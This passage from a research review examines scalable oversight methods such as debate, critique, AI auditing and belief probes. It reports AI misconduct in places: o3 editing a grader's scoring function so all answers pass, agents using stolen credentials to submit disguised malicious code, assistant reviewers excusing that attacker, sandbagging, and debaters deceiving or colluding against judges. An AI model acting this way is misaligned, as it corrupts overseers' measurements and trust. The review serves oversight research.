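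Later results are mixed. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, divided six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels and fine-tuned models on one level at a time. The models improved mostly on levels near the one they were trained on. When the gap between training and test levels was large, accuracy could fall below what it had been before fine-tuning.

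Kordi and colleagues measured difficulty by how often thousands of other models had failed each question, and this measure was only weakly related to how hard people found the question. Their hardest level therefore contains questions that people could label easily. The study shows that training on questions from a narrow band of difficulty can generalize poorly, but it doesn't contradict the finding that labels on questions easy for people can improve answers to questions hard for people. Some of the bands also contained fewer than 80 questions, which is little data for fine-tuning.

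The training method also seems to matter. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small problems about networks of connected points and tested them on larger ones. Every method except plain fine-tuning improved results on the larger problems, and reinforcement learning helped most, though accuracy still fell as the problems grew. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) trained student models on their own answers with guidance from a teacher model. Students trained on primary school arithmetic scored, on average, within two points of those trained on very hard mathematics, and a mixture of difficulties generally worked better than either. Because the guidance came from the teacher model, the result doesn't show how well training on human labels would generalize from easy questions to hard ones.

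### Describing the evaluator in the prompt

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) propose telling the model how good its evaluator is. During training, each prompt accurately describes the flawed evaluator who will judge the answer. When people later use the model, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training. They hope the model has learned how its answers should depend on the description and can extend that pattern to the better evaluator.

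The researchers tested this on one-digit addition. A user proposed an answer, and the model had to say whether it was correct. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while agreeing with it earned $s$ points, where $s$ varied between 0.5 and 1.5. The prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, the researchers set that stated level to 0%, which the model had never seen.

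| Training | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions assigned at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Accurate descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Random descriptions did not help, so the model must have used the meaning of the actual descriptions. But only six of nine training runs learned to follow the descriptions, and the other three kept agreeing with users.

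The reward was also less misleading than it may seem. Whenever $s$ was below 1, which was half its range, the correct answer earned more than agreement did, so the model already had an incentive to be right. It only had to extend that pattern to a stricter evaluator.

In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on political articles with descriptions of their slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. An automated grader rated 64.8% of its answers even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without the descriptions. The original model had scored 82.0%, so the descriptions prevented just under half of the drop caused by training on slanted articles.

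It is unclear whether the method would help with questions that nobody can answer reliably. Given a description of a perfect evaluator, a model could report what it believes, or it could again act as a human simulator and report what people would expect a perfect evaluator to say. Both behaviors fit training data that comes entirely from real, limited evaluators. A test on one-digit addition cannot distinguish them because people know the answers, so both behaviors would give the same ones.

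### Why a good test score does not separate the two

The other experiments have the same limitation. Hase and colleagues tested models on university questions that were harder than the training questions but still had a reliable answer key written by people. A model could match that key either by saying what it believes or by predicting what a knowledgeable person would write. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions that no amount of human effort can reliably label, such as unsolved scientific ones.

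To tell the two kinds of model apart, researchers need questions that the people being simulated would get wrong, that the model could answer correctly, and whose answers researchers can verify without relying on those people. Ordinary exam questions don't work because experts get them right, and unsolved questions don't work because researchers can't verify the answers.

Researchers can meet all three conditions by choosing less knowledgeable evaluators, as in the experiment with children's labels that Burns and colleagues suggested. If a model correctly answered questions that the children get wrong, that would be evidence that it isn't simulating children. It could still be simulating adults, who would give the same correct answers.

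Automatic checks can go further than an evaluator's own judgment. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to judge whether programs are correct by training on an engineer's accurate labels. Developers then try it on programs with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. If a set of tests exposes the faults, the developers can see whether the model reports them or repeats the engineer's opinion. But a model that predicts the test results would also pass. It would differ from an honest model only on programs that pass every test and are still wrong, and the developers have no labels for those. The same problem remains when they train only a probe, rather than the whole model, on easy questions.

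## Can assistance or independent checks repair human answers?

Developers can keep hard questions in training and either help people judge the answers or use a check that does not depend on human opinion.

One argument for keeping people as judges is that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Few people could say which two numbers multiply to make 8,633, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 89 × 97 works. Similarly, a programmer who would never have found a bug may recognise it when someone points to the line and gives an input that makes the program fail.

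A person can reject a long proof after finding one bad step, but must check every step to accept it. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) gives the example of an AI-written report on public policy or a scientific experiment, which people cannot usefully rate if they don't understand the science. The hope is that other AI models can do most of the search for errors and leave people with questions they can answer.

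### Critique, decomposition and debate

The simplest form of help is critique, in which a model lists the faults in an answer and the evaluator checks each one before giving a rating. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2022 on summaries of short texts, and evaluators who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained models to criticise computer code. These models caught more bugs than paid reviewers did, and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless. But they sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, though a person working with a model made fewer false reports than the model did alone.

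Critique helps only if the model mentions the flaws it can detect. Saunders and colleagues found signs that even large models had relevant knowledge they left out of their critiques.

Decomposition splits a hard question into parts that a person can judge. In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise whole novels by summarising short sections, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. An evaluator could rate any step by reading only the text that went into it. People who had read the books gave the final summaries 6 out of 7 only 5% of the time, a score that was about average for human-written summaries. The method can also hide omissions. If the first summary leaves out a detail in chapter two that matters only because of something in chapter thirty, people rating later steps can't notice, because they read only the summaries.

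Two proposals from 2018 use decomposition to train increasingly strong models. In iterated amplification, a person answers each hard question by giving parts of it to several copies of a model. Developers train a new model to match the resulting answers, then repeat the process with copies of the new model. In recursive reward modelling, developers train models to help people evaluate answers, then use those assisted evaluations to train the next model.

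Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, uses competition to choose which part of an argument a person should check:

1. Two models defend different answers to a question.
2. They take turns to present evidence and attack each other's claims.
3. A human judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

Suppose one debater's case rests on ten claims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for six levels. The bottom level has a million claims, too many for a person to check. But the opponent needs to dispute only one claim at each level, so the debate follows a single path and the judge has to settle only the last claim. If a false case always contains a false claim at every level, and the opponent can always find it, the honest side wins.

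Complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, makes this more exact. A judge with limited time can check a written solution to any problem in a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that researchers believe is much larger. But perfect debaters would need unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives rules that let an honest debater always win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with no limit. Under these rules, people check individual steps of a model's reasoning, so the method suits problems that the model can solve in steps a person could judge.

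### Scoring assisted people against experts

Researchers can test whether assistance works by scoring assisted non-experts against experts, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest. The non-experts use the model to answer the questions, or train it, without help from the experts. Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021, and researchers now call it sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups.

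Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tested a simple form of AI assistance in 2022. Non-experts chatted with a language model to answer specialist exam questions and questions about stories too long to read in the time allowed. They did substantially better than the model alone or people working without it, so people could use an unreliable assistant without adopting all its mistakes. But nobody had trained the model on these people's approval, and such training could have made its mistakes harder to notice.

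### Experiments with debate

The first experiments with written arguments were discouraging. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people arguments for a right and a wrong answer to each question about a long passage. The arguments did not make people more accurate, though selected extracts from the passage did.

Longer debates worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a story that they had read and the judge had not. Debaters could support their case by showing the judge short quotations from it. The researchers compared this with "consultancy", in which one person argues for an answer that is right half the time and the judge can ask questions. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, although the debates were about a third shorter.

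The judges' errors also had different causes. In debates, 46% of their errors came from a mistake by the honest debater, which better debaters might avoid. In consultancies, 52% came from the consultant hiding the relevant evidence, which a more skilled consultant would presumably do better.

Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), again using stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without a debate. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive, without using any correct answers, and this made the judges more accurate. A more persuasive single adviser can defend right and wrong answers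 equally well, but in a debate the honest side becomes more persuasive too.

These results are good evidence that debate helps when the judge lacks a text that the debaters have. They are weaker evidence about judges who lack skill, because a genuine quotation can settle a question about a story, but most technical disputes have nothing equivalent. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested more kinds of question in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), with weaker models as the judges instead of people. Debate beat consultancy on every task. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but that comparison gave mixed results on mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

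In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested debate under conditions closer to real disagreements, with judges who already had opinions about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate between two models made these judges up to about ten percentage points more accurate than consultancy did. Judges who already accepted mainstream science gained more than sceptics.

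*Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) found that debate gave model judges little or no help in deciding whether someone had secretly sabotaged the code of an AI safety study. Having many agents each investigate one possible kind of sabotage raised the AUROC by about 0.09, but that difference could be due to chance. People do badly at this task without help, and the experiment did not test whether debate would help them more than it helped the models.

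We can't learn much from either the successes or the failures about debates between models far more capable than people. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Irving said that models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of argument. People can argue for hours and make hundreds of points, and he expects superhuman models could too.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate relies on the honest side being able to find the flaw in a false argument. Beth Barnes and her colleagues at OpenAI found that this can fail even when both debaters are people. Their debaters argued about physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. The researchers kept changing the rules to block ways for the dishonest side to win, until they found one they could not block.

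Dishonest debaters won by giving a long, complicated argument that was wrong somewhere, although neither debater knew where. The honest debater could say that the argument probably contained a mistake, but the dishonest one could reply that an opponent who knew of a mistake could point to it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Someone can know that an argument is wrong without being able to locate the error. For example, a computer can quickly establish that a thousand-digit number has factors other than 1 and itself, but finding them may be practically impossible. A dishonest debater could claim that the number has no such factors, split the possible ones into ten ranges, and assert that each range contains none. At least one of these assertions would be false, but the honest debater would have no practical way to tell which. The honest debater could show the judge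 the quick test instead, but there may be no such alternative for a hard scientific question.

Irving expects that this problem with debate could also affect amplification, and methods in which a model judges answers against written principles, once questions are too hard for people to supervise reliably. All of these methods depend on a model's ability to explain why an answer is wrong, but even a very capable model may be better at producing evidence for a false claim than against it.

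Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offer a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). They give the two models different jobs. In simplified form:

1. The prover splits its main claim into smaller ones.
2. The estimator says how likely each smaller claim is to be true.
3. The prover picks one and asserts that the estimate is too high or too low.
4. The prover splits that claim in the same way, and the process repeats until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

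The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose an argument has 100 steps of a kind that is wrong one time in a hundred, and nobody can tell the wrong ones from the right ones. The estimator gives each step a 99% chance of being true. If mistakes are independent, the chance that every step is true is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

The argument therefore doesn't establish its conclusion. The prover can't gain by challenging an estimate, because it can't identify the wrong step either.

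But the same tactic could defeat an honest prover. If all 100 steps are true and the estimator still gives each a 99% chance of being true, the prover has to convince a person that the right figure for a step is 100%, and people can't reliably judge so small a difference. The method's guarantee therefore assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the estimates for the smaller claims make little difference to the estimate for the main one. An argument can be stable if several independent lines of evidence support its conclusion, but not if it depends on every step in a chain of 100. The guarantee also assumes that an honest prover knows which of its own claims are true. Under these and some further conditions, the honest side can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

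No one knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Irving, who helped design the method, said in the 2026 interview that there is still no good solution to obfuscated arguments. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) explores a different approach, in which a single model must prove its answer to a verifier, with no opposing debater.

Even if this problem were solved, debate would still depend on human answers. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton and colleagues, 2025) sets out other conditions debate would need to meet to produce the right training signal, including good human input and a guarantee that training explores enough possible behaviour. Debate reduces a hard question to an easier one, but if people consistently misjudge the easier question, a debater can win by steering the debate towards it.

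### Yudkowsky and Irving on superhuman models

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, debated Irving in August 2026 at ILIAD III, an alignment conference. According to the transcript by gustaf (2026), Yudkowsky thinks that aligning a superintelligence is beyond current human institutions, or anything close to them. Irving indicated strong disagreement.

Yudkowsky argued in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that a model trained on human ratings would learn the raters' systematic errors. He also argued that setting AIs against each other stops working once they can coordinate, since two systems with different goals could agree to deceive the person judging them.

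Debate partly answers the first argument, because a debater can win by exposing an error that its opponent is exploiting. But the judge must understand why it is an error, which becomes less likely as the subject gets harder. The second argument is more difficult to assess. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither can increase its reward in a single debate by helping the other win. They would collude only if they had goals outside the debate, and a training method that looks sound on paper cannot rule out such goals.

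Irving disagrees with Yudkowsky, but he does not trust existing methods. He thinks the leading companies' plans, which combine oversight by models with character training and monitoring, could work, but says nobody has a strong argument that they will. He compares a fixed human evaluator to a weak opponent in the board game Go. A program trained only to beat that opponent learns moves that exploit its weaknesses, and loses badly to a strong player.

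Irving hopes that models that are close enough to behaving well will help people supervise their successors, and that each generation's feedback will bring the next closer to good behaviour. The same process could make small faults larger. Irving wants researchers to work out which training methods lead to which result before anyone builds a superintelligence, and he favours slowing development now.

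According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't give any single current approach more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

### When the evidence is too long to read

People may also have to rely on AI assistants because there is too much to read, even if they could understand all of it. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers tried to work out what the agents had done. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Semafor estimated their combined length as roughly that of 10,000 novels.

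The researchers had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of which was wrong. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The assistants also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an attacker used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The assistant's summary did not make the deception clear. When the researchers asked a second assistant to review the case, it suggested the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had approval from other agents. A second opinion did not help here, because both assistants made excuses for the attacker.

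GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the attack. METR found no case of an assistant lying but was not confident that it would have detected one.

The researchers could check some of the work against independent evidence. For example, the transcripts did not record when each action happened, so they estimated the times and tested their method on 20 actions for which OpenAI could retrieve the exact time. These exact times were a small set of gold labels for one narrow question. The researchers had no such labels for an agent's motives, so they had to read extracts that the assistants had selected. They believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the assistants' errors, but no person could have read so much in the time available.

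Researchers can measure how good such assistants are by using some transcripts whose contents they already know. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested models on transcripts that people had labelled for misconduct. The best models caught nearly all cases of cheating on a task and about 80% of sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities, when the threshold was set to wrongly flag 5% of innocent transcripts. The sandbagging labels are unusually reliable because researchers had typically told a model to underperform and then removed the instruction from the transcript.

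These error rates would still cause trouble in a large investigation. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. The auditor flags 80 of them, along with 495 innocent ones, so only about one in seven of the flagged transcripts is a real case, and 20 cases go unnoticed. If the error rates are known, investigators can still estimate how common the behaviour is:

$$\frac{0.0575 - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.05} = 0.01$$

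Here 0.0575 is the share of transcripts that the auditor flagged, and the result is the correct 1%. This is why Hall and Thompson consider AI auditors useful for measuring how often misconduct happens but not for catching every case. However, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false positive rate. If the auditor actually flagged 5.5% of innocent transcripts in the new data, investigators who still assumed 5% would estimate a misconduct rate of about 1.7% instead of 1%.

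### Proofs that a computer can check

Some answers don't need a human to judge them. For example, in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, a small program checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic and a short list of basic assumptions. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how persuasive it looks or how long it is.

AI models can now use such checks for research that few people could assess quickly. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that the company had a version in Lean a day later. On October 26, OpenAI also released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically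 well defined in four dimensions. This result, which Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) describes in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, settles half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set that each carry a million-dollar prize.

Checked proofs also make a good supervision signal, because a model gets no reward for a persuasive mistake and people don't have to be able to find the proof or even follow it. This is partly why Irving's new research organisation, Resolution, plans to automate work on alignment theory.

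However, Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5 instead of 3. Anyone who forgets this convention can write a statement that looks right but means something else. A statement can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. For example, "Every even prime number greater than 2 ends in 7" is true because there are no such numbers. If someone accidentally writes impossible conditions, a model can prove any conclusion from them and get the full reward.

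A specialist can read the formal statement of a famous theorem about whole numbers in a few minutes, but for quantum Yang–Mills theory, people first have to agree on what it means for the theory to exist and whether the formal definitions capture that. A committee of five outside experts accepted OpenAI's result in November. According to *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the result, a judgement no proof checker could have made.

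People must also decide what a theorem implies outside mathematics. In late November, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand quantum computers, with proofs checked in Lean. The main one was a much faster quantum method for solving certain lattice problems. A panel of cryptographers still had to work out whether the method endangered codes in use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the method does not break the American standards, but that the attack will probably improve.

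These tasks are much smaller than checking a proof line by line, and experts can take their time over them. But most questions have no formal statement. Nobody knows how to write "this drug is safe enough" or "this research plan is promising" in Lean without first making most of the judgements that the proof was supposed to replace.

### Software tests

Tests apply to far more programs than proofs do, but they check only the cases someone thought to include. In 2023, Jiawei Liu and colleagues increased the number of tests for a popular set of programming problems 80-fold. The share of AI-written programs that passed fell by as much as 19–29%, depending on the measure, so many programs that had counted as correct were wrong.

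Tests can also miss qualities that matter to the people who will use the code. In 2025, METR gave 18 tasks from real software projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none of it was good enough to add without further work. Typical problems were missing documentation, untidy code and too few new tests. Current models are much better at programming, but rewarding them only for passing tests still doesn't train them to fix such problems.

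A model may even be able to change the test. Hall and Thompson describe how OpenAI's model o3, asked to build a system for a programming contest, found that it shared some code with the program grading it. It edited the scoring function so that every answer would pass, so its score no longer measured the quality of its work. Developers can prevent this trick by running the grader where the model can't reach it, but only if they anticipate it.

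### Outcomes that arrive later

For predictions, developers can wait and see what happens. One common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose a model thinks that there is a 70% chance of rain. If it says so, its average penalty, by its own estimate, is

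$$0.7 \times (1-0.7)^2 + 0.3 \times (0-0.7)^2 = 0.21$$

If the model reports a 100% chance of rain, its average penalty rises to 0.30. It therefore gets the lowest average penalty by reporting its actual estimate. The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues used outcomes more simply, by having customers rate the chatbot after they saw what they had bought.

The main drawback is delay. A weather forecast takes a day to score, but a claim about the long-term effects of a drug could take decades, and developers need feedback while they are still training the model. They can ask about past events instead, if the model has not learned the results from its training text.

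Outcomes are also harder to use when the advice changes what happens. If a model predicts that a bridge will collapse and engineers close and repair it, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. A randomised trial can help by comparing similar cases in which people did and did not follow the advice. But no one would run such a trial on a bridge, and some decisions happen only once.

Someone also has to observe the outcome. In the diamond vault example, waiting longer would not expose the theft if the only evidence came from the camera the system had tampered with. A person who opened the vault would discover the theft, unless the system could fool that person too.

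## What is a model's belief, and why make it the target?

On questions that people can't judge even with help, developers could train a model to report what it believes instead of what people would approve of. This requires a way to measure the model's beliefs, and it improves the answers only if those beliefs are right more often than people are.

### Burns's argument

In 2022, Collin Burns, later the first author of the weak-to-strong experiments, argued that researchers might find a model's beliefs without any human labels:

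1. Evaluators can't reliably judge a superhuman model's claims, and rewarding only the claims that people can check would waste much of what the model could offer.
2. A model that predicts text well will probably represent whether a statement is true, because this helps it predict what comes next. A text that has been accurate so far will probably stay accurate.
3. Neural networks often represent such properties in a simple way, for example as a single direction in the space of their activations.
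4. Truth has a logical structure that few other properties share. If "the diamond is in the vault" is true, then "the diamond is not in the vault" is false. Researchers could search the activations for something that obeys such rules.

Burns and three co-authors had already tried a search of this kind, called contrast-consistent search, on existing models.

The second step is least secure on questions that nobody can answer, because human writing doesn't contain the answers. Burns imagined a prompt that lists many such questions, each with its correct answer. If a model knew the answers, it should continue the list correctly, which would require it to represent that the list so far was true. But no such lists exist, so ordinary training may never lead a model to do this. Burns gave the idea a 75–80% chance of being right, provided developers could change the prompt or the training if necessary.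 Christiano replied that the odds were better than even, at least for models somewhat beyond human level. For him the main question was whether reporting the truth is simpler for a network than working out which answer will get the lowest loss.

Burns had three worries:

- **The search is unreliable.** It sometimes did no better than chance. Burns expected ordinary research to fix this.
- **Knowledge may have no link to language.** MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, plays better than any person but never learned to connect what it knows to sentences. A language model could have some knowledge of the same kind.
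- **The search may find the wrong thing.** A model trained on human writing also represents what a person would say, which is usually just as consistent as the truth.

Burns hoped to deal with the last problem by using very hard questions. On these, a prediction of what people would say should be near 50%, because people don't know the answer, while the model's own belief should be confident. This could work where people recognise their ignorance, but not where they are confidently wrong, as with a faulty program that passes every test they try.

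Burns was also careful about what the experiments had not shown. They did not show that:

- future models will represent truth simply on questions people can't answer
- existing models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense
- the search can distinguish a model's belief from what a person would say
- it can recover knowledge that people lack
- it can catch a model that is actively deceiving people
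- it is ready for practical use

Researchers have sorted statements into true and false using only a model's activations, without labels, and with surprising accuracy. This worked even when a prompt had led the model to give false answers.

### Three ways to define a belief

The simplest definition equates a model's belief in an answer with the probability the model assigns to it. Anyone who can see the output probabilities can measure this, but it also depends on wording. A model that is certain about the capital of France still divides its probability between "Paris" and "the city of Paris". A model playing a flat-Earther will also give high probability to claims it would otherwise deny.

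Others look for beliefs in the model's activations, usually with a probe. A probe's result can differ from the model's output, so it could expose a model whose output contradicts its beliefs. But a probe will pick up any pattern that matches its training labels, including patterns that have nothing to do with belief.

The third definition looks for answers that stay stable under rewording and guide what the model does. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of lying, counts an answer as a belief only if the model answers related questions consistently, which larger models do more often. Smolin and Wilder tested their version on medical screening, a game of hidden roles called Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. For each of 500 cases per subject, they gave models 16 prompts. Some asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision, such as whether to test a patient for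 kidney disease or accept a bet at certain odds. They then estimated a single degree of belief $z$ for each case and modelled the chance of a "yes" to decision $j$ as

$$\ln\frac{P_j}{1-P_j} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

A stronger belief therefore always makes "yes" more likely, and the prompts differ only in how strong the belief must be and how sharply the answer changes. If a model had no consistent belief about a case, no single number could predict its replies. For the most capable models, the estimates ordered pairs of replies correctly roughly 80–95% of the time, while weaker models were much less predictable.

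In the best models, asking for a probability captured over 90% of this predictive power. That is encouraging for developers, although these models had no obvious incentive to misreport their beliefs. Beliefs also changed as models reasoned. When two models reasoned about the same case several times, about half the variation in their stated probabilities depended on which line of reasoning they happened to write. Developers therefore have to decide whether to target a model's belief before or after it reasons.

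A model's explanations of its choices can be inaccurate even when the choices are consistent. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models to choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated on four qualities. A simple formula fitted to earlier choices predicted 80% of new ones, but the quality the models named as most important matched the one inferred from the formula only 61% of the time. The formula may be wrong about some choices, but even a model that reports its beliefs about the world could misreport its reasons.

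Models can also abandon their stated beliefs under pressure. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) challenged 16 models on facts such as 2 + 2 = 4 and the reality of the Moon landings, without offering evidence against them. In some conversations they got the model to agree that it and the user were partners, then insisted that partners must share beliefs. Some of the challenges led models to abandon the facts or decline to judge, though some newer models resisted longer. The researchers were searching for arguments that worked, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. A model that gives in may also still hold the belief and have only stopped reporting it, and we can't tell whether it has from its words alone.

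### Four criteria for a belief inside a model

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) recommend looking for a model's beliefs in its internal activations. Economists can learn what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts. A model has no use for money, but researchers can see and alter every activation. Some object that a language model only predicts words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its methods. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people track the truth because doing so helps them reproduce. The paper proposes four criteria for belief, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

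**Accuracy** means the readout is mostly right about things the model ought to know. Researchers can test this only on settled facts, where many other properties coincide with truth, such as being what most Westerners believe. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe that was over 80% accurate on plain statements like "Penguins can fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added statements containing "not", its accuracy on common facts fell to 40–60%.

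**Coherence** means the readout follows the rules of logic and probability and ignores superficial wording. If it gives "the cup is to the right of the dog" a probability of 90%, it should give "the dog is to the left of the cup" 90% too, and "the cup is not to the right of the dog" 10%. Researchers can check this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 100%. Burns's search relies on coherence, but coherence alone isn't enough, because the opinions of most Westerners can be coherent too.

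**Uniformity** means that the same readout works across subjects. Developers need this property most, because they can check a readout only on questions with known answers but want to use it on others. The evidence is discouraging. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) found that the direction of truth could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions that separated right from wrong answers on school science, biology and common misconceptions. In two of three small models, the directions were nearly at right angles. A readout tuned on science questions worked on similar subjects but not on misconceptions, where a model's belief would be most useful as an alternative to human opinion. A more elaborate readout might still work across all three.

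**Use** means that the representation affects what the model does. Suppose researchers find the activation for "umbrellas keep people dry" and push it towards "false". If the model then recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain, it was probably using that representation. Marks and Tegmark edited activations in this way to test whether a model's true-or-false judgements would change. No general test for use exists, because honest and deceptive models would both use the truth, but for different purposes.

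Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that the methods of the time were inadequate, and they leave open whether any model has a representation that meets all four criteria. A failure could come from either the model or the measurement. For example, a probe may give wrong results on sentences containing "not" even though the model understands them. In 2024 they also doubted that behaviour alone could reveal stable beliefs. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken that doubt for the best current models, at least on questions that call for a single probability.

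### Do models know more than they say?

If a model always said what it believed, training it to report its beliefs would change nothing. The best-known evidence of a gap comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They measure knowledge of a fact by how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}$$

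The score can be external, using only the model's output probabilities, or internal, using its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every external one.

For example, the researchers asked the model Gemma 2 which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. They compared each of two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of four wrong ones, giving eight pairs.

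| Score | Pairs in the right order | $K$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| Probability of calling the answer true when asked | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| Probe on the activations | 8 of 8 | 1 |

The full study used about 1,700 questions whose answers are hard to guess, on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the correct one if it never appeared, and had another model mark them. They trained the probe on separate questions. Across three models with seven to nine billion parameters, $K$ was on average 40% higher for the probe than for the best external score, though the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. A 40% gap would mean, for instance, putting 70% of pairs in the right order instead of 50%.

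On about 7% of the questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one. Most of this knowledge was hard to use. When the researchers used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%, but it would have reached 32% if the samples had always included the correct answer.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, suggest that many such gaps may come from a badly placed cut-off between "yes" and "no". They asked a small model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It answered "yes" every time, although half were invalid, while a probe separated valid from invalid with an AUROC of 0.96. The model's preference for "yes" over "no" was weaker for the invalid conclusions, and the strength of that preference alone gave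 an AUROC of 0.89. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without looking inside the model. In a larger model, the probe's advantage over the output nearly disappeared.

A misplaced cut-off can't explain the 40% gap, because $K$ depends only on the order of the scores, which a cut-off doesn't change. But Villuri and colleagues found that when models write their own answers, ten features of the visible text can predict correctness as well as a probe does. Gekhman and colleagues' probe was also trained on answers marked right or wrong, while the external scores involved no such training. Part of the gap could therefore reflect what the probe learned about the task.

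Other results are mixed. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a simple readout trained on a few dozen examples often estimated economic statistics, especially obscure ones, better than the model's written answers did. The paper by Armstrong and colleagues also originally claimed a large gap, but its current title is *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

In larger models, much of the gap may come from failed recall. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts in its test but failed to recall 26–34% of them when answering directly. When the models could think first, they missed only 11–12%. Developers can therefore recover some of a model's knowledge by letting it think before answering, and they need a readout only for what is still missing from its answers.

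### Do models know when they don't know?

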